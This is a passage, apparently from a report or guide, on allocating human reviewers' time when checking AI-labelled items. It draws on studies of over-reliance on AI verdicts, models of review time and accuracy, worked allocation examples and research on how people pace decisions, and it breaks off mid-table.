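### Showing evidence without a verdict

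In a second wave, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups. One worked without help and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 flagged sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
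| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict along with its reasoning, a confidence score, or both. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. Raw search results made no detectable difference, and neither did a "debate" with one AI argument for each verdict.

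Only the search results with selected quotations helped raters where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's sources may still be useful when its conclusion is not. A rater who reads a relevant quotation without the AI's verdict must decide what it shows and may get it right. The AI's verdicts were also especially unreliable on these sentences because the team had selected them for low AI confidence. Two in five verdicts were wrong, compared with one in eight in the full set.

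In a follow-up, the researchers showed search results and quotations to raters from the whole pool and collected enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because earlier participants could take part again.

A third wave makes this explanation more plausible. By then the pool had more experience, and raters without help had reached 74.1% accuracy on the flagged sentences. The quotations no longer had a detectable benefit, as combined accuracy was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence score now reduced individual accuracy on the flagged sentences to 70.0%. A team that tests an assistant on new reviewers should therefore test it again after they have had some practice.

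The pace of work also changed between waves.

| Wave | Sentences | Groups with AI help | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 611 with confidence of 0.75 or lower | Nine of ten | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up | The same 611 | All | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Third | All 1,918 | Three of four | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Help, practice and difficulty all varied between waves, so the table cannot isolate the effect of difficulty or establish that uncertain sentences take people almost twice as long. The third wave was the slowest, even though it covered all the sentences again. In the second wave, every form of AI help lengthened the average time per sentence, and raters who saw only search results took longest.

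In a side experiment that bears more directly on time, the researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. These raters worked more slowly. Without AI help, their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant increase, while their accuracy on all the flagged sentences hardly changed. The extra effort may have gone where it was most useful, but the bonus did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from over-relying on them.

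### Whether time helps more on flagged items

A signal is good enough to direct review time if an extra minute of review improves accuracy more on the items it flags than on the others. Low AI confidence alone does not show that an item would benefit more from the extra time.

Fifty questions in *ConfidenceBench* ask for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of a lucky guess, so any threshold would send these questions to a person. But a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 28% of them right. The same volunteer scored 56% on questions about specific words in well-known books. This was only one person, and ten minutes per question might have helped with a few of the fifty, but relying on low confidence alone would have used a lot of reviewer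 time on questions that few people could answer.

Reviewers can also make answers worse, so the gain from review is the number of errors they fix minus the number of right answers they spoil. In Bui and Mai's study, two AI models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Each also reviewed another model's answers, of which 786 were right. The first fixed 98 errors but spoiled 122 right answers, which lowered the score to 762. The second fixed 93 errors and spoiled 66 right answers, which raised it to 813. The models' solo scores did not predict this difference, and a team that measured only how many errors reviewers catch would have preferred the first model.

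Google DeepMind's signal passes part of the test. On the flagged sentences, replacing the AI's verdict with the raters' majority vote raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. On the other sentences, the published totals imply that the AI was right on about 92% and the raters on about 82% (or 87%, with the appendix's figure), so sending those sentences to the raters would have lowered accuracy. But Jain and colleagues did not vary the minutes per sentence, so their result shows where human judgment is more accurate than the AI's, but not whether raters would do better with four minutes on a flagged sentence than with two.

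To answer that, a team can extend its timing trial. It assigns flagged and unflagged items at random to a short or a long review, which makes four groups, and compares how much the long review raises accuracy on flagged and unflagged items. The sample-size formula for a timing trial still applies, but p(1 − p) is summed over all four groups and the difference between the two gains replaces p₁ − p₂. Suppose a long review raises accuracy from 60% to 72% on flagged items and from 92% to 94% on the others, a difference in gains of 10 points. Each group then needs about 450 answers, or 560 with the 25% allowance, which makes about 2,240 for the whole trial. If the long reviews take more than one extra minute, the team should divide each gain by the extra minutes reviewers spent, since they may use all the available time on a flagged item but not on an easy one.

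### Learning which tasks need labels

Sometimes reviewers' time has to be divided between whole tasks, to get a reliable average for each one. A company might want to know the share of complaints that concern late delivery in each of 50 regions, or the AI's error rate in each class of sentence. The AI can label everything cheaply, and human labels correct its bias, but nobody knows in advance on which tasks the AI is a good substitute for people. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) offers a method for learning this while spending the human-labelling budget.

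For each task, the method averages the AI's answers over a large pool and corrects that average by the difference between human and AI answers on the items that people have labelled. It gives the AI's answers a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they track the human ones. Let A be the variance in human answers that remains after this use of the AI. With n human labels, the variance of the estimated average is A/n, so one more label reduces it by about A/n². If w is the task's importance and c the cost of a label, the value of the next label per unit of cost is

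I = wA / (cn²)

Giving each label to the task with the highest I leads to label counts proportional to √(wA/c). If two tasks differ only in A, with values of 4 and 1, the harder task should get only twice as many labels, because each extra label adds less benefit than the one before. If c is the number of reviewer minutes each label takes, the budget is total reviewer time. A task whose labels take four times as long then gets half as many labels and twice as many minutes in total.

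Since A is unknown, the method starts with a few labels per task (three in the experiments) and estimates it from those. Three answers can agree by luck, and a hard task would then look easy and get no more attention for a long time. To guard against this, the method adds a safety margin ρ to the estimated standard deviation √Â:

I = w(√Â + ρ)² / (cn²)

The method uses an upper confidence bound, a value that A is unlikely to exceed. The margin above the estimate of A is wide when a task has few labels and narrows as more arrive. After each label or batch, the software updates its estimates and picks the task with the highest I. It never drops a task permanently, because a neglected task's index rises relative to the others as they gain labels. Ye and colleagues used a simplified margin in their experiments.

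In a simulation with 100 survey questions, the method needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split to reach the same error, at budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 labels. In a replay of a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer at budgets of 2,000 labels or more. One reason for the smaller reduction is that the real questions differed less in remaining variance. The hardest had about ten times the variance of the easiest, while in the simulation the variances could differ by a factor of more than 50. Because the method assigns labels in proportion to the square root of the variance, a tenfold difference in variance gives the hardest question only about three times as many labels as the easiest.

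In the survey, an even split had lower error than the method when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question. Yes-or-no questions caused most of this problem. If the first several people all happen to answer yes, the estimated variance drops and the software moves to other questions while the estimate is still wrong. An even split also had lower error when the researchers made the questions equally difficult. When they instead made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than an even split's.

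A high value of A is a reason to collect answers from more people, not to spend longer on one item. Part of A comes from people answering inconsistently. When the survey's respondents answered the same questions twice, their two answers agreed at 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a perfect model of each person would leave some variance. Averaging over more people reduces that noise, while giving one reviewer ten more minutes may not. The time saved also has to justify the setup. If each label takes a minute, a 4.5% saving on 4,000 labels is three hours, which is worthwhile mainly when the same kind of work recurs.

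## Working out how many minutes each item should get

Ye and colleagues divide labels between whole tasks. When the team has to divide minutes between single items, the time–accuracy curve takes the place of the variance. Let tᵢ be the minutes spent on item i, Aᵢ(tᵢ) the chance that its final answer is then right, wᵢ its stakes and T the time budget. The team chooses the times to

maximize Σ wᵢAᵢ(tᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢ ≤ T and every tᵢ ≥ 0

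In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied a version of this problem in which an algorithm handles some items alone and the rest share a fixed budget of human effort. They tested it on eye photographs that doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. Leaving some photographs to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors on the others lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. They measured effort by the number of doctors who graded a photograph, so the result supports dividing effort unevenly but does not show the effect of extra minutes.

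### The equal-marginal-gain rule

Suppose another minute on one item would add 5 points of stakes-weighted accuracy, while the last minute on a second item added only 2. Moving a minute from the second to the first raises the total by about 3 points. The split can be the best one only if no such move helps, which means that for some number λ

wᵢAᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ for every item that gets time, and wᵢAᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every item that gets none

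Here A′ is the marginal gain. In *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, Srivastava and Bullo derive the first condition for a person who must watch many camera feeds in limited time. λ is useful in itself because it is roughly the value of one more minute of budget.

The obvious method is to start with no time on any item, then give each short slice of time to the item where it helps most until the budget runs out. This "greedy" method finds the best split, to within the size of a slice, as long as each slice on an item helps less than the one before.

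Suppose a reviewer has two minutes to judge two items without AI help, one clear (d = 1) and one murky (d = 0.2), with equal stakes. On the Φ(d√t) curve, the best split is 99 seconds for the clear item and 21 for the murky one, which gives both a marginal gain of 6.8 points per minute. Average accuracy is then 72.4%, compared with 71.0% for a minute each.

So it may be best to give the harder item less time. In the experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), participants had a limited total time, and to earn the most they had to settle for much weaker evidence on hard decisions than on easy ones. The researchers chose the rewards and difficulty levels to produce this result, so it shows only that such cases are possible.

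### Accuracy with AI advice

A reviewer with an AI assistant doesn't start from a coin toss. If the AI has confidence p in its answer and the reviewer takes that number at face value, her accuracy after t minutes is

A(t) = p·Φ((L + 2d²t) / (2d√t)) + (1 − p)·Φ((2d²t − L) / (2d√t)), with L = ln(p/(1 − p))

L is the AI's confidence in log-odds. It is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%. After t minutes, the reviewer's own evidence, measured on the same scale, favours the correct answer by 2d²t on average, with a standard deviation of 2d√t. She overrules the AI only if her evidence against its answer exceeds L.

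The first term covers the items on which the AI is right, a share p of the total. On these items, L and the reviewer's evidence usually support the same answer, and she goes wrong only if misleading evidence outweighs L. The second term covers the AI's mistakes, where she answers correctly only if her evidence outweighs L. At p = 50%, L is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(d√t). *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses an equivalent formula for an operator who starts with a belief about what a camera will show.

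With d = 1, consider 1,000 items at 95% confidence, of which 50 are wrong. If the reviewer spends one minute on each, she corrects about 16 of the 50 mistakes and spoils about 6 of the 950 right answers, so accuracy rises by about 1 percentage point. Other times give these results:

| Minutes on the item | Accuracy at 60% confidence | Accuracy at 95% confidence | Average gain per minute at 95% confidence |
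|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% | – |
| 0.25 | 70.5% | 95.01% | 0.04 points |
| 1 | 84.6% | 95.95% | 0.95 points |
| 2 | 92.3% | 97.56% | 1.28 points |
| 4 | 97.8% | 99.19% | 1.05 points |

In this model, 15 seconds of review adds 10.5 points to the uncertain item but only 0.01 point to the confident one, because the reviewer almost never finds enough evidence in that time to overturn an answer she believes is 95% likely to be right.

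Economists have studied this effect since the 1980s. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that information that barely moves a firm belief cannot change the decision, and so has no value. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, analyzed the case of two possible answers and steadily accumulating evidence. In that case, the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, and people should buy either no information or a sizeable amount.

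Whitmeyer's own result is a reason not to take this too literally. How one measures the quantity of information matters, and if each unit goes to the evidence most useful for the decision, even the first unit has some value. A reviewer who starts by checking whether the cited page exists collects evidence at an uneven rate and may settle an item in five seconds.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the AI's. If she only rereads the quotations that the AI used to reach its verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and becomes too sure of the AI's answer.

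### Comparing blocks of time

The greedy procedure can allocate time badly on curves that start flat, because it compares only the next slice on each item. Suppose a team has 30 items at 60% confidence and 70 at 95%, with 300 minutes and d = 1. A program that assigns time in 15-second slices gives every slice to the 30 uncertain items, since even the fortieth slice on one of them adds slightly more accuracy than the first slice on a confident item. It spends ten minutes on each of the 30 and nothing on the 70, for an accuracy of 96.5%. Spending three minutes on every item would give 97.8%.

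The remedy is to compare whole blocks of time. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, a textbook on collecting information efficiently, describe the same problem with repeated experiments, where a single result may be too noisy to change anyone's mind. They find the number of repetitions with the highest average value per experiment and use that average to compare options. For review time, the steps are:

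1. For each item, list the possible blocks, from the time it has now to every longer time for which the team has an accuracy figure.
2. Divide each block's stakes-weighted gain by its minutes, and keep the item's best block.
3. Give time to the item whose best block has the highest average, and repeat.

With the times in the table, the best first block on a confident item is two minutes, at 1.28 points per minute. The procedure first raises all 30 uncertain items to four minutes, which takes 120 of the 300 minutes. It then gives two minutes to each of the 70 confident items and uses the last 40 minutes to extend 20 of those to four minutes, which results in an accuracy of 98.0%.

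The same steps work with accuracies measured in a timing trial. They also work for the court ruling, where a reviewer learns nothing useful in the first three minutes and then finds the answer. If four minutes on such an item raise accuracy from 60% to 96%, they count as one block that adds 9 percentage points per minute.

Powell and Ryzhov note that their rule assumes the budget is large enough to finish the block. This can matter in a small batch, where a four-minute block is no use if only three minutes are left. Srivastava and Bullo show that, with S-shaped curves (flat, then steep, then flat again), each item should get either no time or more than some critical amount. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but their fast approximation always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Running out of time partway through a block matters little in a batch of hundreds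 of items with short blocks, because the procedure leaves at most one block unfinished.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) prove in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* that when all items have the same S-shaped curve, the best plan gives equal time to some items and none to the rest, which can look unfair. If the curve flattens from the start, an even split over all the items is always best. In their model, an item without human time earns nothing, whereas here it keeps the AI's answer, so a team should compare the gains from review, not total accuracies. With 100 items at 95% confidence and 50 minutes, either approach adds little. Half a minute on each item adds 0.17 right answers on average, and about two minutes on each of 24 items adds 0.64.

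### One hundred items, one hundred minutes

This example uses an invented batch to illustrate the formula, not to forecast results for any real team. The batch has 100 items with equal stakes. The AI's confidence is 95% on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The AI is well calibrated, d is 1 throughout, and the time budget is 100 minutes. Without any review, accuracy would be 84.5%.

- **Even split.** Each item gets one minute. Accuracy is 95.95% on the 70 confident items and 84.6% on the 30 uncertain ones, or about 92.6% overall.
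- **All minutes on the uncertain items.** Each of the 30 gets 3 minutes and 20 seconds and reaches 96.7%. The other 70 stay at 95%, and overall accuracy is about 95.5%.

In this model, no other split does better than the second. At 3 minutes and 20 seconds, the marginal gain on an uncertain item is still 2.0 points per minute, while the best possible block of time on a confident item averages only 1.28. Reviewing confident items becomes worthwhile once each uncertain item has had about four minutes, which takes a budget of about 120 minutes. At a marginal gain of 2.0 points per minute, ten more minutes of reviewing would produce at most 0.2 more right answers.

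The uneven split is still more accurate when the AI's mistakes are harder to spot than its right answers are to confirm. If the evidence is only half as clear on items where the AI is wrong, and the reviewers don't know this, accuracy falls to 90.0% with the even split and to 93.5% with the uneven one. A two-level rule, such as the one Rastogi and colleagues tested, is a milder version of the uneven split.

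The 3 minutes and 20 seconds should be an average for the class, not a quota for each item, because d varies within the class. If a reviewer has spent a long time on an item without leaning either way, the item is probably murky and more time will probably gain little. Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, had 23 students judge whether more dots were moving left or right, and paid them according to the number moving in the direction they chose. For most of them, a model in which people require less evidence as time passes fitted the data better than one in which the requirement stays fixed. In that task, hard choices also had less money at stake, which made stopping early more sensible.

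### When the confidence is wrong

The case for skipping the 70 confident items depends on the AI being right on 95% of them. Suppose it is right on only 80%, but reviewers still believe the 95% figure. To find the new accuracy, the team changes p to 80% where it gives the shares of right and wrong AI answers, but keeps L at 2.94 because L reflects what the reviewers believe.

| Share of the 70 on which the AI is right | What reviewers assume about the 70 | Even split | All minutes on the 30 |
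|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 92.6% | 95.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| 95% | Nothing (they ignore the AI on all items) | 84.1% | 95.5% |

The even split now comes out slightly ahead. To find the break-even point, let q be the true share of right AI answers among the 70. Moving all the minutes to the 30 uncertain items produces 3.62 more right answers there. It also gives up what a minute on each of the 70 would have achieved, which is to correct 31.8% of the AI's mistakes and spoil 0.67% of its right answers. The two splits are equally good when

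70 × [0.318(1 − q) − 0.0067q] = 3.62

which gives q of about 82%. An AI that states 95% and is right 82% of the time is overconfident by 13 points, which is close to the average gap between confidence and accuracy that Hsiao measured for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a standard prompt. A team should therefore check the accuracy of its confident items before it stops reviewing them.

The third row shows that correcting the reviewers' beliefs is a better remedy than an even split. If reviewers know that the AI is right on only 80% of the confident items, they overrule it more readily, and the even split gives 87.5%, a gain of 2 points. The best split in that case, 51 seconds on each of the 70 confident items and 81 seconds on each of the 30 uncertain ones, adds only another 0.2 points, giving 87.7%. If the reviewers go on believing 95%, no split of the 100 minutes gets much above the 86.3%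 reached by spending about a minute and a half on each of 32 randomly chosen confident items and 1.7 minutes on each uncertain one.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion by modeling workers who divide limited effort among projects. Workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI then makes the joint results worse. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit as it improves, but more slowly. The result is theoretical, and the workers in the model choose their own effort, whereas in the 100-item example the team sets the minutes.

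Distrusting the AI can lower accuracy too, as the last row of the table shows. A reviewer who ignores the AI and spends one minute on an item is right 84.1% of the time, so on a confident item she lowers accuracy by 11 points. She would need 2.7 minutes to match the AI. Having such reviewers skip the confident items saves time and avoids this loss of accuracy.

The 82% break-even point depends on the reviewers' ability, and with less able reviewers (d = 0.5) there isn't one. One minute is too short for them to overturn an answer they think is 95% likely to be right, so they would leave almost every mistake in place, however many there were. Moving the minutes to the 30 uncertain items is then always better than an even split, but a large number of mistakes among the other 70 would get through. More accurate confidence scores would help these reviewers more than changing how their time is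 divided.

### Unequal stakes

Unequal stakes can reverse the items' order of priority. In the 100-item example, a well-calibrated confident item should get a block of time once its stakes are about 1.6 times those of an uncertain item.

Suppose ten of the 70 confident items concern drug doses and each have a weight of 20, while every other item has a weight of 1. The best plan gives each dosage item about 4.7 minutes, each uncertain item about 1.8 minutes and the other 60 confident items no time. Accuracy rises from 95% to 99.5% on the dosage items and drops from 96.7% to 91.0% on the uncertain items. Overall accuracy, counting every item equally, falls from 95.5% to 94.3%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the plan had failed, but stakes-weighted accuracy rises from 95.2% to 97.7%.

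An organisation may also care more about a mistake that no person had a chance to catch than about one that a reviewer missed. Raghu and colleagues represent this by multiplying the algorithm's unreviewed mistakes by a penalty. Even a large penalty need not send every item to a person. In their eye data, they could identify a group of photographs, 35% to 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no mistakes, so no penalty would justify spending doctors' time on them. However, a group with no mistakes in past data may still have some in the next batch.

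### A minimum look at every item

Some teams require a person to look at every item, for legal reasons or because they don't trust the confidence scores. In the 100-item example with a well-calibrated AI, spending 15 seconds on each of the 70 confident items takes 17.5 minutes, which leaves 2 minutes and 45 seconds for each uncertain item. Overall accuracy drops from 95.5% to 95.1%, because the uncertain items get less time and the 70 quick checks together add less than a hundredth of a correct answer on average.

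A glance can improve accuracy much more if reviewers use it for a specific check. Suppose a five-second check of whether the AI's source exists and names the right person exposes 20% of the AI's mistakes (an invented figure) and never raises a false alarm. The check adds 1 percentage point in five seconds, or 12 points per minute, six times the marginal gain on the uncertain items in the original plan. Checking all 70 items takes about six minutes and raises overall accuracy to 96.1%. So a team that has to look at everything should give reviewers a quick test and measure how many mistakes it catches.

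Adding more such checks does not always help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer who tests an AI's claim through a series of small checks and rejects it if one fails. Each extra check gives the reviewer another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake, and it leaves less of the reviewer's fixed effort for each check. In their matrix multiplication example, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort does not. The example depends on assumed values for how demanding each check is, and no human reviewers took part.

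### Reviewers of different skill

In the accuracy formula, d and t appear only as d²t, so a reviewer whose evidence is half as clear needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy. With d = 0.5, the best first block on a 95% item is about eight minutes instead of two, and it averages only 0.32 points per minute.

Suppose two reviewers, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0.5, have 50 minutes each to review the 30 uncertain items between them. If they take 15 items each, the first gets 96.7% right and the second 82.5%, an average of 89.6%. They do better if the first takes 24 items, at about two minutes each, and the second takes 6, at more than eight minutes each. Both then get 92.8% right. A team can't divide the items this way if it requires everyone to review the same number per hour.

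Skill usually varies by topic as well. Suppose one reviewer needs a quarter of the time a colleague needs on tax questions, and half the time on medical ones. The colleague should take medical questions first, despite being slower at both. Giving a weak reviewer a very long time is worthwhile only if she has the knowledge the items require.

Tight time limits affect weak reviewers most. In the theoretical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who are bad at verifying AI output may accept it unchecked when time is short, including some who would have done the work by hand if they had more time. Under the accuracy formula, weak reviewers also have little reason to check confident answers, because with d = 0.5 a full minute on a 95% item improves accuracy by only about 0.01 point.

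## How reviewers divide their time when left alone

Computing and enforcing a time allotment for each item takes work, so a team could let reviewers pace themselves instead. To match a computed split, a reviewer has to work at a good overall speed and slow down on the items where extra time helps. Experiments suggest that people manage their overall speed fairly well but divide their time between items less well.

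### Too long on choices that hardly matter

Most of this research involves people working without AI. Oud and colleagues (2016) studied choices in which the hard cases were also the least important. Someone who likes two snacks almost equally finds it hard to choose, yet loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one. With limited time, she should decide quickly and move on to choices with more at stake. Participants spent too long on these close choices, and they did better when the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, had already reported that people consistently waste time this way.

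Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) question whether this is a mistake. In *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, they varied the cost of time in a laboratory experiment and argue that a rational person may well take longer over small-stakes decisions, and may make more mistakes on the slow ones. One reason is that people often have to compare two options before they can tell that they are nearly equal, and by then they have spent the time. This is a good objection to studies that only correlate time with stakes or mistakes. It is weaker against the cut-offs, because participants could have stopped earlier by themselves and would have gained by it.

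Bhui's experiment with moving dots seems to point the other way, since most of the students required less evidence as time passed, as an efficient decision-maker would. The stopping rule that Bhui tested approximates the best possible one for that task:

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here b(t) is the lead in evidence that a person requires after t seconds, c is the cost of each second, σ₀² is the variance of the options' values and α is the noise in the evidence. The required lead starts at σ₀²/(2c) and falls to half that after α²/σ₀² seconds. This falling threshold improved on a fixed one mainly by correctly predicting that very slow answers would be rare.

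However, Bhui estimated c separately for each student. A student who dawdled would have received a low c and could still have followed a curve of the right shape. The result therefore shows that people lower their standards as a decision drags on, but not that they lower them soon enough. Oud and colleagues used their cut-offs to test that, so both findings can be true. Bhui's students also had unusual help, because they knew how the numbers of dots were distributed and saw after each answer how many dots had moved each way.

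In both experiments, difficulty was a sign that little was at stake, but in review work it usually isn't. A sentence about a court ruling may be both hard to check and important, so the only reason for a reviewer who gets stuck on it to move on is that more time may not help.

### Finding a good overall pace

*Knowing When to Move On* (Jarvstad, Rushton and colleagues, 2012) provides the most favorable evidence. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, or did mental arithmetic. After practicing, they had a fixed total time in which to answer as many or as few questions as they liked, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Know When to Move On*. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and the points were worth money. They earned nearly as much as they would have with perfect timing, and did equally well on both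 tasks.

These participants mainly had to choose a speed for a kind of question they had practiced, whereas Oud's had to divide their time between important and unimportant choices. The scoring is also forgiving. Suppose that accuracy follows the simple curve Φ(d√t), with t in seconds and d = 0.5, and that moving to the next question takes 4 seconds. The points earned per second are then

(2Φ(d√t) − 1) / (t + 4)

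The best pace is about 2.7 seconds per question. Taking twice as long loses only 8% of the points, and taking half as long loses 7%, which is reassuring for a team that lets reviewers choose their own speed. A manager with two reviewers who work at quite different speeds can compare their right answers per hour before asking either to change.

When people choose how long to spend also matters. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, gave participants a visual search task in which a right answer paid less the longer it took. In some rounds participants had to set their time before starting, and in others they decided while searching. Overconfidence in their own ability and dislike of uncertainty helped predict the times they set in advance. Neither predicted the times they chose during the task, which depended on their skill and on the cost of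 time. A model that assumed people maximize their payoff also predicted those choices better than a model that included the biases.

If this carries over to labelling, a team should be wary of asking reviewers in advance how many minutes they will need for a class of items. Reviewers may judge the time better once they are working. However, searching for a target on a screen takes much less time than reading a ruling, and the participants had already practised in the first part of the experiment.

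### Felt difficulty and giving up

Psychologists have long asked how students divide their time when learning lists of words or facts. According to an older theory, called discrepancy reduction, a student keeps studying an item until she feels she knows it well enough. This would explain why students spend the longest on the items they find hardest. It also implies that a student might never stop studying an item she cannot learn. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* uses the term "labor in vain" for longer study that does not improve memory.

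Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, propose a different stopping rule. In their model, a student sets aside what she already knows and starts with the easiest remaining item. She works on each item until she feels that her progress has stalled. They compare her to an animal that leaves a feeding place when it finds less food there. She should leave an item sooner when time is short or when many easier items are waiting.

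This resembles the equal-marginal-gain rule, except that people estimate the slope of the time–accuracy curve from how much progress they feel they are making. The other waiting items determine how steep the slope must be to justify staying. Under this rule, people leave finished and hopeless items alike, which is sensible because neither would benefit from another minute now. But Metcalfe and Kornell point out that learning may stall only temporarily, so a student may do well to come back later. Reviewers can do this only if the software lets them reopen an item. The feeling of progress is also a poor guide on items like the court ruling, where the answer appears all at once.

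People give up on the right items, but they do it slowly. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) gave participants word analogies to complete, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" They picked an answer, rated their confidence, and then either submitted the answer or opted out. A right answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out scored zero.

| Group | Opted out of | Accuracy, submitted | Accuracy, opted out | Seconds, submitted | Seconds, opted out |
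|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, "I don't know" button | 13.3% | 73.6% | 29.7% | 30.1 | 32.1 |
| Online participants, "I don't know" button | 12.8% | 74.4% | 33.9% | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Online participants, "skip" button | 14.8% | 76.9% | 36.6% | 13.1 | 19.6 |

They chose items well, because submitting an answer with a 34% chance of being right would have lost 0.64 points on average. But the online participants spent almost 50% longer on the problems they abandoned than on the ones they answered. By a rough calculation, the abandoned problems took up about a fifth of their working time. The buttons also saved no time overall, since a third online group that had to submit every answer worked at about the same speed.

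Ackerman explains the pattern with three stopping rules. People submit an answer once their confidence reaches a required level, which falls the longer they think. They submit their best guess when they reach a personal time limit. They opt out when their confidence drops below a lower level, which averaged between 30% and 39% in these groups. This lower level should have risen with time if people became less patient with slow progress, as Metcalfe and Kornell's model might suggest, but it did not change detectably. However, most participants opted out of only a few problems, and participants varied greatly.

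Escalating an item is the closest a reviewer can come to opting out. These results suggest that reviewers could choose reasonably well which items to escalate, but would spend longer on those items before escalating them than on the items they decide themselves. The delay could be longer or shorter in real review work, because the analogies required no searching and the procedure made people choose an answer before opting out.

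Item order and time limits also affect how people divide their time. In *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*, pupils without a time limit spent an average of 4.9 seconds on easy items when the items were ordered from easy to difficult, and 8.4 seconds when the order was reversed. They spent 9.6 seconds on difficult items in the first order and 14.4 in the second. With a 5-second limit, all the averages were between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds, and pupils spent almost no extra time on difficult items. Sorting the queue differently may therefore change how reviewers divide their time when they set their own pace.

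The fairest comparison between chosen and imposed times keeps the total the same. *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning* (2015) did this with English speakers learning Dutch words. Some saw each word pair 24 times for 1 second, some 12 times for 2 seconds, some 6 times for 4 seconds and some 3 times for 8 seconds, while others paced themselves within the same total time per list. The self-paced group remembered more than most of the other groups, but no more than the group with 2-second presentations, which was the best fixed schedule. None of the fixed schedules gave hard words more time than easy ones, which is the main reason to compute a split. Tullis (2010) noted in *On the Effectiveness of Self-Paced Learning* that few studies had found better performance when learners controlled their own learning.

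### Fact-checkers with a calibrated AI

Reviewers with an AI assistant can also use its confidence to decide where to spend their time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested how people do this. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, as about two-thirds were. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities against known answers. Participants worked at their own pace and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy.

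Participants took 46.8 seconds per statement on average and reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. An AI probability near 0% or 100% means the AI is confident, and 50% means it is completely uncertain. Participants searched less and spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain the statement was true than when its probability was 50%. This looks like a sensible division of effort, much like the one under the equal-marginal-gain rule.

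Yet it achieved almost nothing. Participants were right on 73.5% of the statements, and someone who simply followed the AI would have been right on 73.3%. The work took nearly 600 hours in total. The overall figures hide a gain on uncertain statements and a loss on confident ones, as the estimates at four AI probabilities show:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
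|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The accuracy formula used to compute review minutes assumes that reviewers overrule a confident AI only on strong evidence, but these participants did so on weak evidence. They spent less time on statements where the AI was confident, but in that time they could still replace a right answer with a wrong one.

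In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. Under two of these, the AI alone decided the statements it was confident about. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything and see no AI probability | 68.9% | 48.3 |
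| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People judge everything and see one of three rounded AI probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 |
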